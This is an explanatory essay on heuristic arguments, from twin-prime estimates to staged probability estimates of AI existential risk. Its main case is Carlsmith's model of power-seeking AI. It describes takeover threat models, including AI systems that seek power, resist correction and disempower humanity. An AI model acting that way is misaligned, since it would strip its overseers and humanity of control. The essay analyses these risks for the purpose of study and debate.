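# Heuristic arguments in estimates of AI risk, and how their failures are explained

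## What a heuristic argument is

A heuristic argument supports a best guess without proving it, and a consideration nobody had thought of may later overturn the argument. Mathematicians use such arguments to judge whether an unproved conjecture is likely to be true, and physicists use them to work out how heat spreads through a room without following each molecule. People also rely mainly on heuristic arguments to estimate the risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where they put probabilities on events that have never happened. The clearest examples come from mathematics, because mathematicians can write down every step and often check the guess afterwards.

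*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) distinguishes heuristic arguments from proof and sampling. A valid proof settles a question permanently, but someone who accepts only proofs has no basis for even a tentative answer until one is found. Sampling means running a simulation many times, or listing many primes, and counting what happens. This produces a number without explaining it. A heuristic argument works out the expected answer from how the system or mathematical object is built, assuming that no further structure changes the answer.

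Sampling also fails when an event is very rare. Testing random inputs to tell whether a computer circuit switches on with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶ or 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ trials, more than any computer could run. Someone who studies the wiring may notice that the output is on only when 256 apparently unrelated conditions hold, each with probability 1/2, and can immediately estimate 2⁻²⁵⁶. If two of those conditions turn out to agree almost always, the estimate doubles.

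### Defeasibility

A conclusion is defeasible when it is reasonable to accept it now but further reasons could overturn it. Most everyday conclusions are defeasible. For example, if a neighbour's car is in the drive, she is probably at home. If a friend has just seen her at the airport, that is an argument against the conclusion. If instead the car broke down a month ago and has not moved since, its presence is no longer a reason to think she is in, though this doesn't show that she is out. The sensible guess is then whatever it would have been without seeing the drive.

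Philosophers call the airport report a rebutting defeater and the breakdown an undercutting defeater. The two are easy to confuse, and the confusion matters in debates about risk because refuting an argument for danger does not provide an argument for safety.

Since any single heuristic argument is open to revision, one has to weigh all the available arguments together. If Alice gives a reason to believe a statement and Bob gives a reason to doubt it, one needs a way to combine them into a single best guess. Christiano and colleagues call a procedure that does this a heuristic estimator. They listed six properties that a good estimator should have and knew of none with all six, so in practice people combine arguments by judgement.

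A sound argument can also move the guess further from the truth. Suppose three unknown quantities are each either +1 or −1, and the best guess for their sum is 0. If someone proves that one of them is +1, the best guess rises to 1. But if the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the valid argument has increased the error from 1 to 2. A person who picks arguments in order to mislead can usually exploit this.

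### The presumption of independence

The expected value of a quantity X, written E[X], is the average of all the values X might take, weighted by their probabilities. Calculating E[XY] exactly requires knowing how X and Y are related. The presumption of independence is the rule that someone who doesn't know this should start with the estimate E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. For two events, this means estimating the probability that both happen by multiplying their probabilities. The estimate has to change if someone notices a relation between X and Y.

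The idea predates the 2022 paper. The mathematician Terence Tao stated it in nearly the same form in a 2012 blog post. He added that once a relation is known, one should account for it and treat whatever is left over as independent.

Heuristic arguments also work well outside number theory. Suppose 15 frictionless balls start at random positions on the left half of a pool table, each moving in a random direction at one metre per second. Tracking all the collisions is hopeless. But if we treat the balls as independent, each has almost exactly a 50% chance of being on either side after twenty seconds, so the chance that most of them are on the left is also about 50%.

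Not knowing of a relation does not show that none exists, but a person who must guess has no better starting point than to assume none, since without information there is no reason to expect a positive correlation rather than a negative one. Christiano and colleagues went through Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated, from a random sample, that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of the conjectures. This estimate measures how widely the method applies, but not how often its conclusions are right, because the problems were open. They also warn that without a formal standard nobody can tell how often equally convincing arguments exist for false conclusions.

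### Twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. How many pairs are there up to a large number N?

By the prime number theorem, a random whole number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For N = 10¹⁸, a billion billion, that is about one in 41. The number x + 2 has the same chance as x. What nobody can calculate exactly is the chance that both are prime at once, and here the presumption of independence comes in: multiply, and get 1/(ln N)². With N numbers to try, the first guess for the number of pairs is

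N/(ln N)².

For 10¹⁸ this gives about 582 trillion, and the true count is about 809 trillion. The two-line estimate is the right order of magnitude, but it is too low by far more than chance could explain with numbers this large.

The trouble is that x and x + 2 are related. Every prime above 2 is odd. If x is odd then x + 2 is odd as well, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a number picked at random, so this one observation doubles the estimate. Larger primes pull the other way. If the two numbers had nothing to do with each other, each would escape being a multiple of 3 with probability 2/3, and both would escape with probability 4/9. In fact x has to avoid two of the three possible remainders on division by 3, which leaves a probability of only 1/3. The estimate therefore needs a further factor of 1/3 divided by 4/9, or 3/4. The same sum for the next primes takes off less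 and less:

| Prime | Chance that neither number is a multiple, if unrelated | True chance | Factor | Correction so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 16/25 | 3/5 | 15/16 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 36/49 | 5/7 | 35/36 | 1.37 |
| all primes | | | | 1.32 |

The product converges to about 1.32, which is the correction of roughly 30% that Christiano and colleagues give. It raises the estimate for 10¹⁸ to 769 trillion. The remaining gap comes from giving every number up to N the same chance of being prime, although smaller numbers are prime more often. If the chance varies with the size of the number, the estimate is within 0.1% of the true count.

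G. H. Hardy and John Littlewood conjectured in 1923 that no further correction is needed in the long run. A proof would have to rule out every other relation among the primes, which is far harder than allowing for the known ones. Nobody has proved even the weaker claim that there are infinitely many twin primes. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other, and other mathematicians cut the distance to 246 the following year. Weijie Su, a statistician and researcher at OpenAI, announced a distance of 186 in September 2026, after working with an internal version of the company's GPT-6 Astra model. Su told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that a proof of the twin prime conjecture was still a long way off.

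### Chance and the overlooked reason

The same method can estimate how many pairs x and x + 1 are both prime. Each number is prime with probability 1/ln N, and no connection between them has yet come to mind, so the first guess is again N/(ln N)². This grows without limit as N grows. If one also treats the pairs as independent, the calculation gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many such prime pairs.

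The only two primes that differ by 1 are 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. In the table above, the true chance in the row for the prime 2 would be 0 instead of the 1/2 for twin primes, which makes the whole product 0. The good argument about twin primes and the worthless one about neighbouring primes are identical until someone considers even numbers.

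An estimate of this sort can therefore go wrong through chance or through an overlooked reason. Chance is easy to see in a short stretch of numbers. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the first guess gives about one twin prime pair, so finding none or two would not be surprising. There are four, beginning at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. On the first guess, the chance of four or more is only 2% or 3%. Correcting for small primes raises the expected number to about 1.6 and the chance of four or more to about 7%. So part of the surprise came from a reason that the first guess left out, and the rest, as far as anyone knows, is luck, but the count alone could not have distinguished the two.

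The probability from such a calculation accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the reasoning left something out. This is how a plainly false statement could get a probability of 1 even when the arithmetic is correct. A cautious person may move the number towards the middle to allow for what they might have missed, but they have to judge how far to move it, because the argument doesn't determine that.

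### Why estimates of AI risk rest on such arguments

Heuristic estimates about primes can at least be checked by counting. The catastrophes that worry AI researchers have no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and the worst of them would leave no survivors to collect data.

There is no agreed model either, so two people can accept the same facts and change their estimates by very different amounts. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* shows how much people disagree about what this means. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years, called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the alarm signal for dangerous AI. The article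 also sets out the opposite possibility, that the ability to solve such problems does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

Governments and companies have to decide how fast to build AI systems before they have conclusive evidence of the risk, and if the pessimists are right, that evidence would be the disaster itself. So people reason from what they know about how AI systems are built and behave. Often they break down how a catastrophe could happen into steps and multiply the probabilities. They then need to ask, as with x and x + 1, whether the steps are related.

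The catastrophe in question is usually called existential risk. Philosophers commonly use the term broadly, to mean human extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation or an irreversible dystopia. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that both sides of the debate use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" almost interchangeably, and proposed keeping "existential risk" mainly for extinction. The correct estimate of the risk depends on which definition is used.

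Paul Christiano, first author on the 2022 paper on heuristic arguments, heads the Alignment Research Center, where the paper originated, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026, Christiano spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Wiblin (2026) published the transcript in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Christiano meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that a person who tried to stop them would have as little effect as a private citizen taking on the US military. Many people would quite likely die, but a takeover could also leave humanity alive and powerless, which is an existential catastrophe on the broad definition but not on the narrow one. Christiano put the chance of a takeover at something like a coin flip if developers built AI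 as quickly and easily as they could, and hoped that the real figure would be much lower because developers would take more care.

Christiano acknowledged in the lecture that any figure is somebody's subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model to consult and no reference class, meaning a set of past cases whose frequency could serve as a starting probability. That opinion can also change. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) repeats figures that the website Gizmodo attributed to Christiano in September, of 4% for a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three. Over the two months before the lectures, Christiano's probability that AI progress would keep accelerating rose from a half to about two thirds.

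Others reject such numbers altogether. The AI pioneer and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk that AI escapes control and wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. According to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026), Jensen Huang, the longtime chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that a 10% figure from Hinton was "not grounded on science". This is an undercutting objection because it challenges the support for the number without giving a reason to think that the danger is small. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a rebutting objection in an April 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote. She called the idea of AI destroying humanity "very unlikely and speculative", arguing that a superintelligent system would not be indifferent to human values such as the wrongness of killing.

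Christiano could accept most of Huang's complaint, because he said in Toronto that nobody can get the probability directly from a model or a record of past cases. If the complaint is right, it leaves the probability unsettled. Lowering the probability requires an argument like Mitchell's, which is as defeasible as the arguments it opposes.

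## Turning a chain of steps into a probability

One way to turn an argument for danger into a number is to list the steps that would have to happen for the disaster to occur, give each a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) for a catastrophe in which AI systems take power from humanity and keep it.

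### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument starts from the idea that power helps with almost any goal. A capable system whose goals differ from what its makers intended would therefore have a reason to gain power and resist correction. Carlsmith considers only systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. These systems must also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people.

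| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
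| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the total the most. On the third premise, Carlsmith expected that giving a system exactly the right goals would be very hard, but he doubted that dangerous systems would often look safe enough to deploy, since ordinary testing should expose many of them. On the fifth, he argued that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the end of human control, and that people would probably react to the first accidents.

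Carlsmith called his result of about 5% unstable. With low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He would also have added a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the total to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises changed. Someone who thinks the first two premises have since come true could set them to 100%, which would nearly produce this increase, since the other four multiply to 9.9%. But the later probabilities would have to change too, because if systems arrive early, there is less time to learn how to make them safe.

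Both totals are now old, and more recent estimates often describe other events. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, TechSpot reported. A year earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". According to TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, that includes people misusing AI and threats to the systems that society depends on. Carlsmith's figure covers neither misuse nor anything short of a permanent loss of power, and it spans nearly fifty years. So 5%, 10% and 25% don't show that the risk is rising.

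### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks estimates of this kind commit what he calls the multiple stage fallacy. A forecaster lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies the probabilities, and gets a small number. Since a forecaster can split nearly any event into stages, the method can make nearly any event look unlikely, including events that later happen.

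The standard example, described in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, which Silver reported as 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. By Silver's numbers he then had a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 75%.

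Arbital allows that a low estimate in August may have been reasonable, but places the mistake in the probabilities for the later stages. The probability for stage five should assume that Trump has already passed the first four, in which case he is evidently a stronger candidate than he looked in August. Forecasters know this rule, but they find it hard to revise their estimates enough for a surprise they have only imagined. They also avoid probabilities like 95%, which sound overconfident. They may also count stages that turn out to be optional. For example, Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that was Silver's sixth stage.

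Yudkowsky concluded that people shouldn't reason this way at all. His other example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps, that he saw no other likely route to revival, and that he had wanted the answer to be high because he would then have signed up. He agreed that it is hard to imagine a string of surprises properly. But businesses routinely predict what share of people will buy something by estimating each step along the way, and Kaufman thinks this works much better than guessing the final figure directly.

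That defence is right about the multiplication, since the rule P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) is a theorem. But a business can check and correct its estimates by counting how many customers get past each step. Nobody can do this for Carlsmith's premises, so the bias Yudkowsky describes could go unnoticed.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, suspected that it had. He observed that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps ends up near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them.

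Carlsmith also wrote the argument with three premises instead of six, which allows a partial test of this. He gave the three premises 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. If the number of steps had determined the answer, halving it should have raised the total a good deal. But the test is weak, because Carlsmith already had the six-step answer in mind and tried to keep his numbers consistent.

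Soares ran the same test on himself. His quick probabilities for the three premises were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His probabilities for the six premises multiply to 69%. The effect seems to have lowered his estimate by eight points even though he was on guard against it. But that is a small part of the gap between 77% and 5%, most of which comes from the two men's different beliefs about AI.

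### Steps that share a cause

How much the later probabilities should rise depends on what the steps have in common. If six independent steps each have a probability of 0.7, the chance of all six is 0.7⁶, or about 0.12.

Now suppose that the world is equally likely to be careless, where each of the six steps has a probability of 0.95, or careful, where each has a probability of 0.45. Someone who doesn't know which world this is should still give each step, taken by itself, a probability of 0.7, the average of the two. But the chance of all six steps is 0.735 in the careless world and 0.008 in the careful one, which averages to 0.37. That is about three times the 0.12 obtained by multiplying six probabilities of 0.7, although no single step has become more likely.

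| Step | Chance, given all earlier steps | Product so far | Product if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.12 |

The chances in the second column rise because each step that happens is evidence that the world is careless. The probability that it is careless is 0.68 after one step and 0.98 after five. A forecaster who gives each of the six steps a probability of 0.7 has unknowingly applied the presumption of independence.

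Whether Carlsmith's premises share a cause in this way depends on facts about AI rather than on arithmetic. In replies printed alongside Soares's comments, Carlsmith suggested that the shared cause could be very fast progress in AI, general incompetence in the world's institutions, or Yudkowsky being right about most things. He was also considering changing his fifth premise, because a world in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage might well lose control entirely. But he saw no real connection between how hard the technical problem is and how well society responds. A forecaster's views on the two can still be correlated if the same body of theory supports pessimism about both.

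One step can also make the next less likely. A frightening accident, for example, could lead to bans and international agreements. Carlsmith expects some such response, and cites the reaction to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Soares expects almost none. He calls the coronavirus a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicts it won't even bring a worldwide end to research that makes viruses more dangerous. He also thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so a warning on that scale may never come.

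### Many routes to disaster, or to safety

A chain of required steps assumes that disaster is avoided if any step fails. Soares objects that disaster could also happen in other ways. Somebody might release a dangerous system by accident, even though it looked unattractive to deploy, or disaster might happen in some unforeseen way that doesn't meet one of Carlsmith's conditions. Carlsmith agrees, and says the product of his probabilities is therefore a lower bound. He doubts that these other routes account for anywhere near half of the risk, because practically every story of this kind involves enormous damage followed by a loss of control. Even if they did account for half, his estimate would only rise from 5% to 10%.

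Soares's larger complaint is that Carlsmith treats catastrophe, not survival, as the outcome that requires several things to happen. Carlsmith had also phrased his argument positively, as three ways for things to go well, and had arrived at a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. But any one of the three was enough, so the argument had the same structure as before, and uncertainty about each one pushes the chance of safety up towards 7 in 8. Soares proposed treating survival as the outcome with several requirements. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Someone who gives these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares offered these numbers as an illustration, not as his own estimates.

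Carlsmith replied that the estimate now depends entirely on the claim that humanity needs all three. Humanity might survive with less time, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If the chance of survival is still 50% when at least one requirement fails, the total chance rises from 22.5% to 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5, or about 61%, even though the three probabilities haven't changed.

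Carlsmith thinks some claims really do consist of many separate parts, such as the prediction that a person will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. Multiplying many probabilities is appropriate for a claim like that. Other claims only seem to have many parts because somebody has divided them up, and telling the two kinds apart takes judgement. A forecaster can check that judgement by writing one chain for disaster and another for survival, since the two results must add up to 100%. A person who accepts both the 5% and the 22.5% has left 72.5% unaccounted for, so at least one chain must have a number that is too low or a missing route to its outcome.

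### Distributions in place of single numbers

The essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the grant-maker Future Fund, criticised staged estimates from the opposite direction. Its writer, a health economist by background, looked for published models that put a probability on each step towards an AI catastrophe and found eleven: Carlsmith's, and ten reviews that put new numbers into it. The essay argues that such models mislead by using a single number for each step when people are so uncertain about the right one.

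Forty-two people interested in AI risk answered questions modelled on Carlsmith's premises, but on the assumption that someone builds artificial general intelligence. Their average answers for the six steps were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%. A simulation then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and the simulation's headline estimate of the risk is 1.6%.

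Using distributions can't by itself have lowered the estimate from 18.7% to 1.6%. If X₁ to X₆ are the answers drawn for the six steps, and the draws are independent, then

E[X₁X₂X₃X₄X₅X₆] = E[X₁]E[X₂]E[X₃]E[X₄]E[X₅]E[X₆].

The right-hand side is the product of the averages, 18.7%. The computer drew each answer independently, so the ordinary mean of the 5,000 products also has to be close to 18.7%. The essay acknowledges that this mean is much higher than 1.6% and near the Future Fund's figure of 15%.

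The lower figure, 1.6%, comes from using a different average, the geometric mean, which is the Nth root of the product of all N results. Very small values pull it down sharply. For example, if two equally likely worlds have risks of 30% and 0.1%, the ordinary mean is 15% and the geometric mean is 1.7%, close to the two figures in the essay. If the safer world's risk were a hundred times lower, at 0.001%, the geometric mean would fall to 0.17%. The overall chance of disaster would hardly change, because nearly all of it comes from the dangerous world.

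The ordinary mean is the right one for a bet. A ticket that pays $100 if disaster strikes is worth $30 in the dangerous world and ten cents in the safe one, so a buyer who doesn't know which world this is should pay about $15. The geometric mean doesn't behave like a probability. Across the same two worlds, it is 1.7% for disaster and 84% for no disaster, which don't add up to 100%. It also depends heavily on how one treats extreme answers. The essay changed answers of 0% to 1% before the simulation. If a single 0% had stayed in, some of the 5,000 products would have been zero, and the geometric mean of all 5,000 would have been zero too.

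The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations. It works there because the average number of civilisations is a poor guide to the probability that there are any. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe holds ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, which makes an empty universe seem astonishing, but the chance of one is 50%. With AI, the simulation averages something that is already a probability, and the average of a probability over the possible worlds is the overall probability.

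Even 18.7% may understate the respondents' own estimates of the risk, because the simulation shuffles their answers and so combines one person's pessimism about the second step with another's optimism about the fifth. If pessimists tend to be pessimistic about every step, the average of each person's own product will be higher than the product of the averages, as in the example of the careless and careful worlds. Respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%, which fits this explanation, although people may also answer the direct question less carefully.

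The essay does establish that its respondents' answers are compatible with very different levels of danger. About 5% of the simulated products were 50% or more. That is a good reason to fund research into which level is the real one, as the essay recommends, but anyone who has to decide before the research is finished should use the ordinary average.

### Multiplying the sceptics' arguments

The political commentator Richard Hanania also multiplies probabilities to reach a low estimate of the risk in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*. He reasons that those who expect AI to kill everyone must defeat every objection, while a sceptic needs only one objection to be correct. If there are ten objections, each with a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

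Hanania then lists eight objections and gives each a probability, which he says he made up. Five of them are that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns (25%), that making AI safe will turn out to be fairly trivial (30%), that AI won't seek power unless somebody programs it to (25%), that progress will stall indefinitely (35%) and that people misunderstand what intelligence is (35%). The other three get 10% each. The chance that all eight fail is 12%, which he takes as the chance that humanity ends.

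This is an eight-step chain, and it has to meet the same standard as Carlsmith's. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the objections are independent, which Hanania himself doubts. He says that the objection about programming may be part of the one about safety being trivial, and that the one about diminishing returns is close to the one about the nature of intelligence. Keeping only the more probable objection in each pair raises the 12% to 22%. A hidden common cause can raise the result further. In the version with ten objections, suppose each has a 39% chance of being right in half the possible worlds and a 1% chance in the other half, which keeps the average at 20%. The chance that all ten fail is then 46% instead of 11%.

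The list also treats each objection as sufficient to prevent disaster, which some are not. For example, one objection is that several powerful AIs might keep each other in check, but Hanania grants that this could bring dangers as well as opportunities. This mistake makes the estimate of risk too low. The list also assumes that humanity dies if all eight objections fail, although refuting the reasons for safety is not an argument for danger. This second mistake makes the estimate too high, and it may not cancel the first.

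Hanania then multiplies the 12% by 0.6 twice, for the chance that a solution exists and the chance that politics would allow it, and arrives at 4%. This is the probability of a danger that people can do something about, which is useful for deciding where to spend money. The probability of the danger itself is still 12%.

A reader pointed out that the argument also works in reverse, since AI could kill everyone in many ways and only one has to succeed. The same calculation that gave Hanania an 89% chance of safety gives an 89% chance of doom if there are ten independent ways, each with a 20% chance. They cannot both be true, so a long list is weak evidence until someone shows that its items are independent and that each would be enough on its own.

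### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these calculations assume that the argument behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for the chance that it isn't. They were concerned with scientific reports that put the risk of some catastrophe at a tiny figure. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the report's argument is sound. The report estimates P(X|A), the probability of X given A. What the public needs to know is

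P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds 0.99 × 0.000000001, or just under one in a billion, to the overall probability. The case where it is flawed adds 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The total is therefore about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. The total would be almost the same if the report's figure were one in a trillion.

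A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though such mistakes can be fatal. The model or theory behind a calculation can also be wrong. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heat. To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues therefore recommend asking separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model is adequate given the theory, and whether the calculation is correct.

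P(X|not A) is the hardest part to set. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so this term isn't the probability that the report's conclusion is false. Physicists once argued that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, had less than a two in a billion chance per year of producing matter that would destroy the Earth. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied on planets and stars having survived similar natural collisions, but observers will always find that their own planet has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected limit on the risk was lower than the old one, at one in a trillion per year.

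An undercutting defeater returns a person to whatever they would have believed without the argument, which is a sensible starting point for P(X|not A). A second argument that doesn't depend on the first can then greatly lower the figure. One safety study of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. If that was wrong, the black holes would be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which is unlikely for black holes that can't evaporate. If they could lose it, any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

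If no second argument is available, one can ask how small P(X|not A) would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Ord and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth would then have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They thought it bold to assume a chance that low without a good reason.

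Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every action that can't be proven safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but with no plausible mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel.

Arguments about AI usually produce larger probabilities, and allowing for a possible flaw in the argument can then raise or lower the estimate. If Carlsmith's original argument has a 70% chance of being sound, and the risk would be 1% without it, his 5% estimate falls to 3.8%. If the risk would be 20% without it, his estimate rises to 9.5%. Someone who believes the risk is 99%, but sees a 10% chance that their argument is flawed and would otherwise say 20%, should also lower their estimate, to 91%.

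### Uncertainty is not safety

It is a mistake to set P(X|not A) to zero and stop worrying because one finds the case for danger unconvincing. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander named the error of reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander, a blogger who at the time put the risk of human extinction from AI at 33%, was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw what fire or the printing press would bring, that the end of humanity is one distant possibility among many, and that society should press ahead.

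Alexander asks what people should think if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, but they wouldn't conclude that there was nothing to worry about. It also wouldn't help to list a hundred things the aliens might want, including killing everyone, and give each a 1% probability. The items would not be equally likely or equally specific, and a person with more imagination could lower the estimated risk by making the list longer.

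Cowen's case is stronger where he warns about bias. Destruction is easy to describe, but it is hard to foresee how a society will adapt, so a person who keeps arguing about the future will drift towards pessimism. If so, the arguments for danger are less reliable than they look, and P(A) should be lower. This still leaves open what to believe once those arguments are set aside, and Alexander complains that Cowen never gives a number.

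Alexander's own rule for total ignorance, which is to say 50%, has the same kind of weakness as the list of a hundred possibilities. A person who knows nothing about the starship could give 50% each to the aliens killing everyone, trading with us and flying past, which adds up to 150%. To use the rule, somebody must first decide how to divide up the possibilities. In practice, as Alexander says, people usually start from how often similar things have happened, and then have to argue about which things are similar.

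## Arguments from history, trends and first impressions

The simplest alternative to a long chain of reasoning is to ask what usually happens. A forecaster can look up how similar cases turned out, extend a trend, or notice that a claim sounds like many others that proved false. These shortcuts take minutes, but new information can overturn them as easily as it can overturn the arguments they replace.

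### Choosing the past cases

A common way to turn the record of AI's reference class into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event happened in s of n past cases, the rule gives (s + 1)/(n + 2) as the chance that it happens in the next case. After 100 cases without a disaster, the estimate is 1/102, or about 1%. It stays above zero because 100 cases can't rule out a rare event.

| AI counted as | Record | Chance of human extinction |
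|---|---|---|
| One more major technology | None of, say, 100 has wiped out humanity | 1% |
| One more prophecy of the end of the world | None of, say, 500 has come true | 0.2% |
| An ordinary hazard to a species | A species lasts something like a million years | 0.01% per century |
| A more capable species arriving among others | At least four other human species lived at the same time as *Homo sapiens*, and all are extinct | 83% or more |

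The arithmetic is sound in every row, so the result depends almost entirely on the choice of class. The counts are also a matter of choice. Counting only 20 truly transformative technologies gives 4.5%, while counting 1,000 inventions gives 0.1%. The record of technologies and prophecies includes no case of human extinction, but nobody would be alive to record one. Tegmark and Bostrom found the same weakness in the collider argument. The comparison with species is no stronger. Nobody knows how far *Homo sapiens* caused the other human species to die out, and elephants are much cleverer than gnats but have no power over them.

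People who expect a catastrophe usually reject reassuring comparisons on the ground that AI is different. Critics find this too convenient, because believers have a reply to every comparison. They answer the history of technology by saying that superintelligence has no precedent in it, and they answer the claim that laws and laboratories would slow an AI system down by saying that a sufficiently intelligent one would find a way around them. The imagined system is also vague enough to differ from any new comparison in whatever way the argument needs. Critics say no observation can count against a belief defended like this, which would explain how people who agree on the facts can give probabilities of catastrophe as far apart as 1% and 50%. They add that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives to consult, so predictions about an unprecedented system based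 on reasoning alone should be less reliable.

The reply is that some reference classes don't fit AI. AI already does some of its users' thinking, which electricity and television never did. The history of those technologies is useful for estimating how long firms take to adopt a new tool, but much less useful for predicting whether AI will eventually do all intellectual work. Exempting AI from a reference class seems fair if the person doing so names the relevant difference and says what observation would show that it doesn't matter. For example, someone may say that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can speed up its own development, which people have begun to measure.

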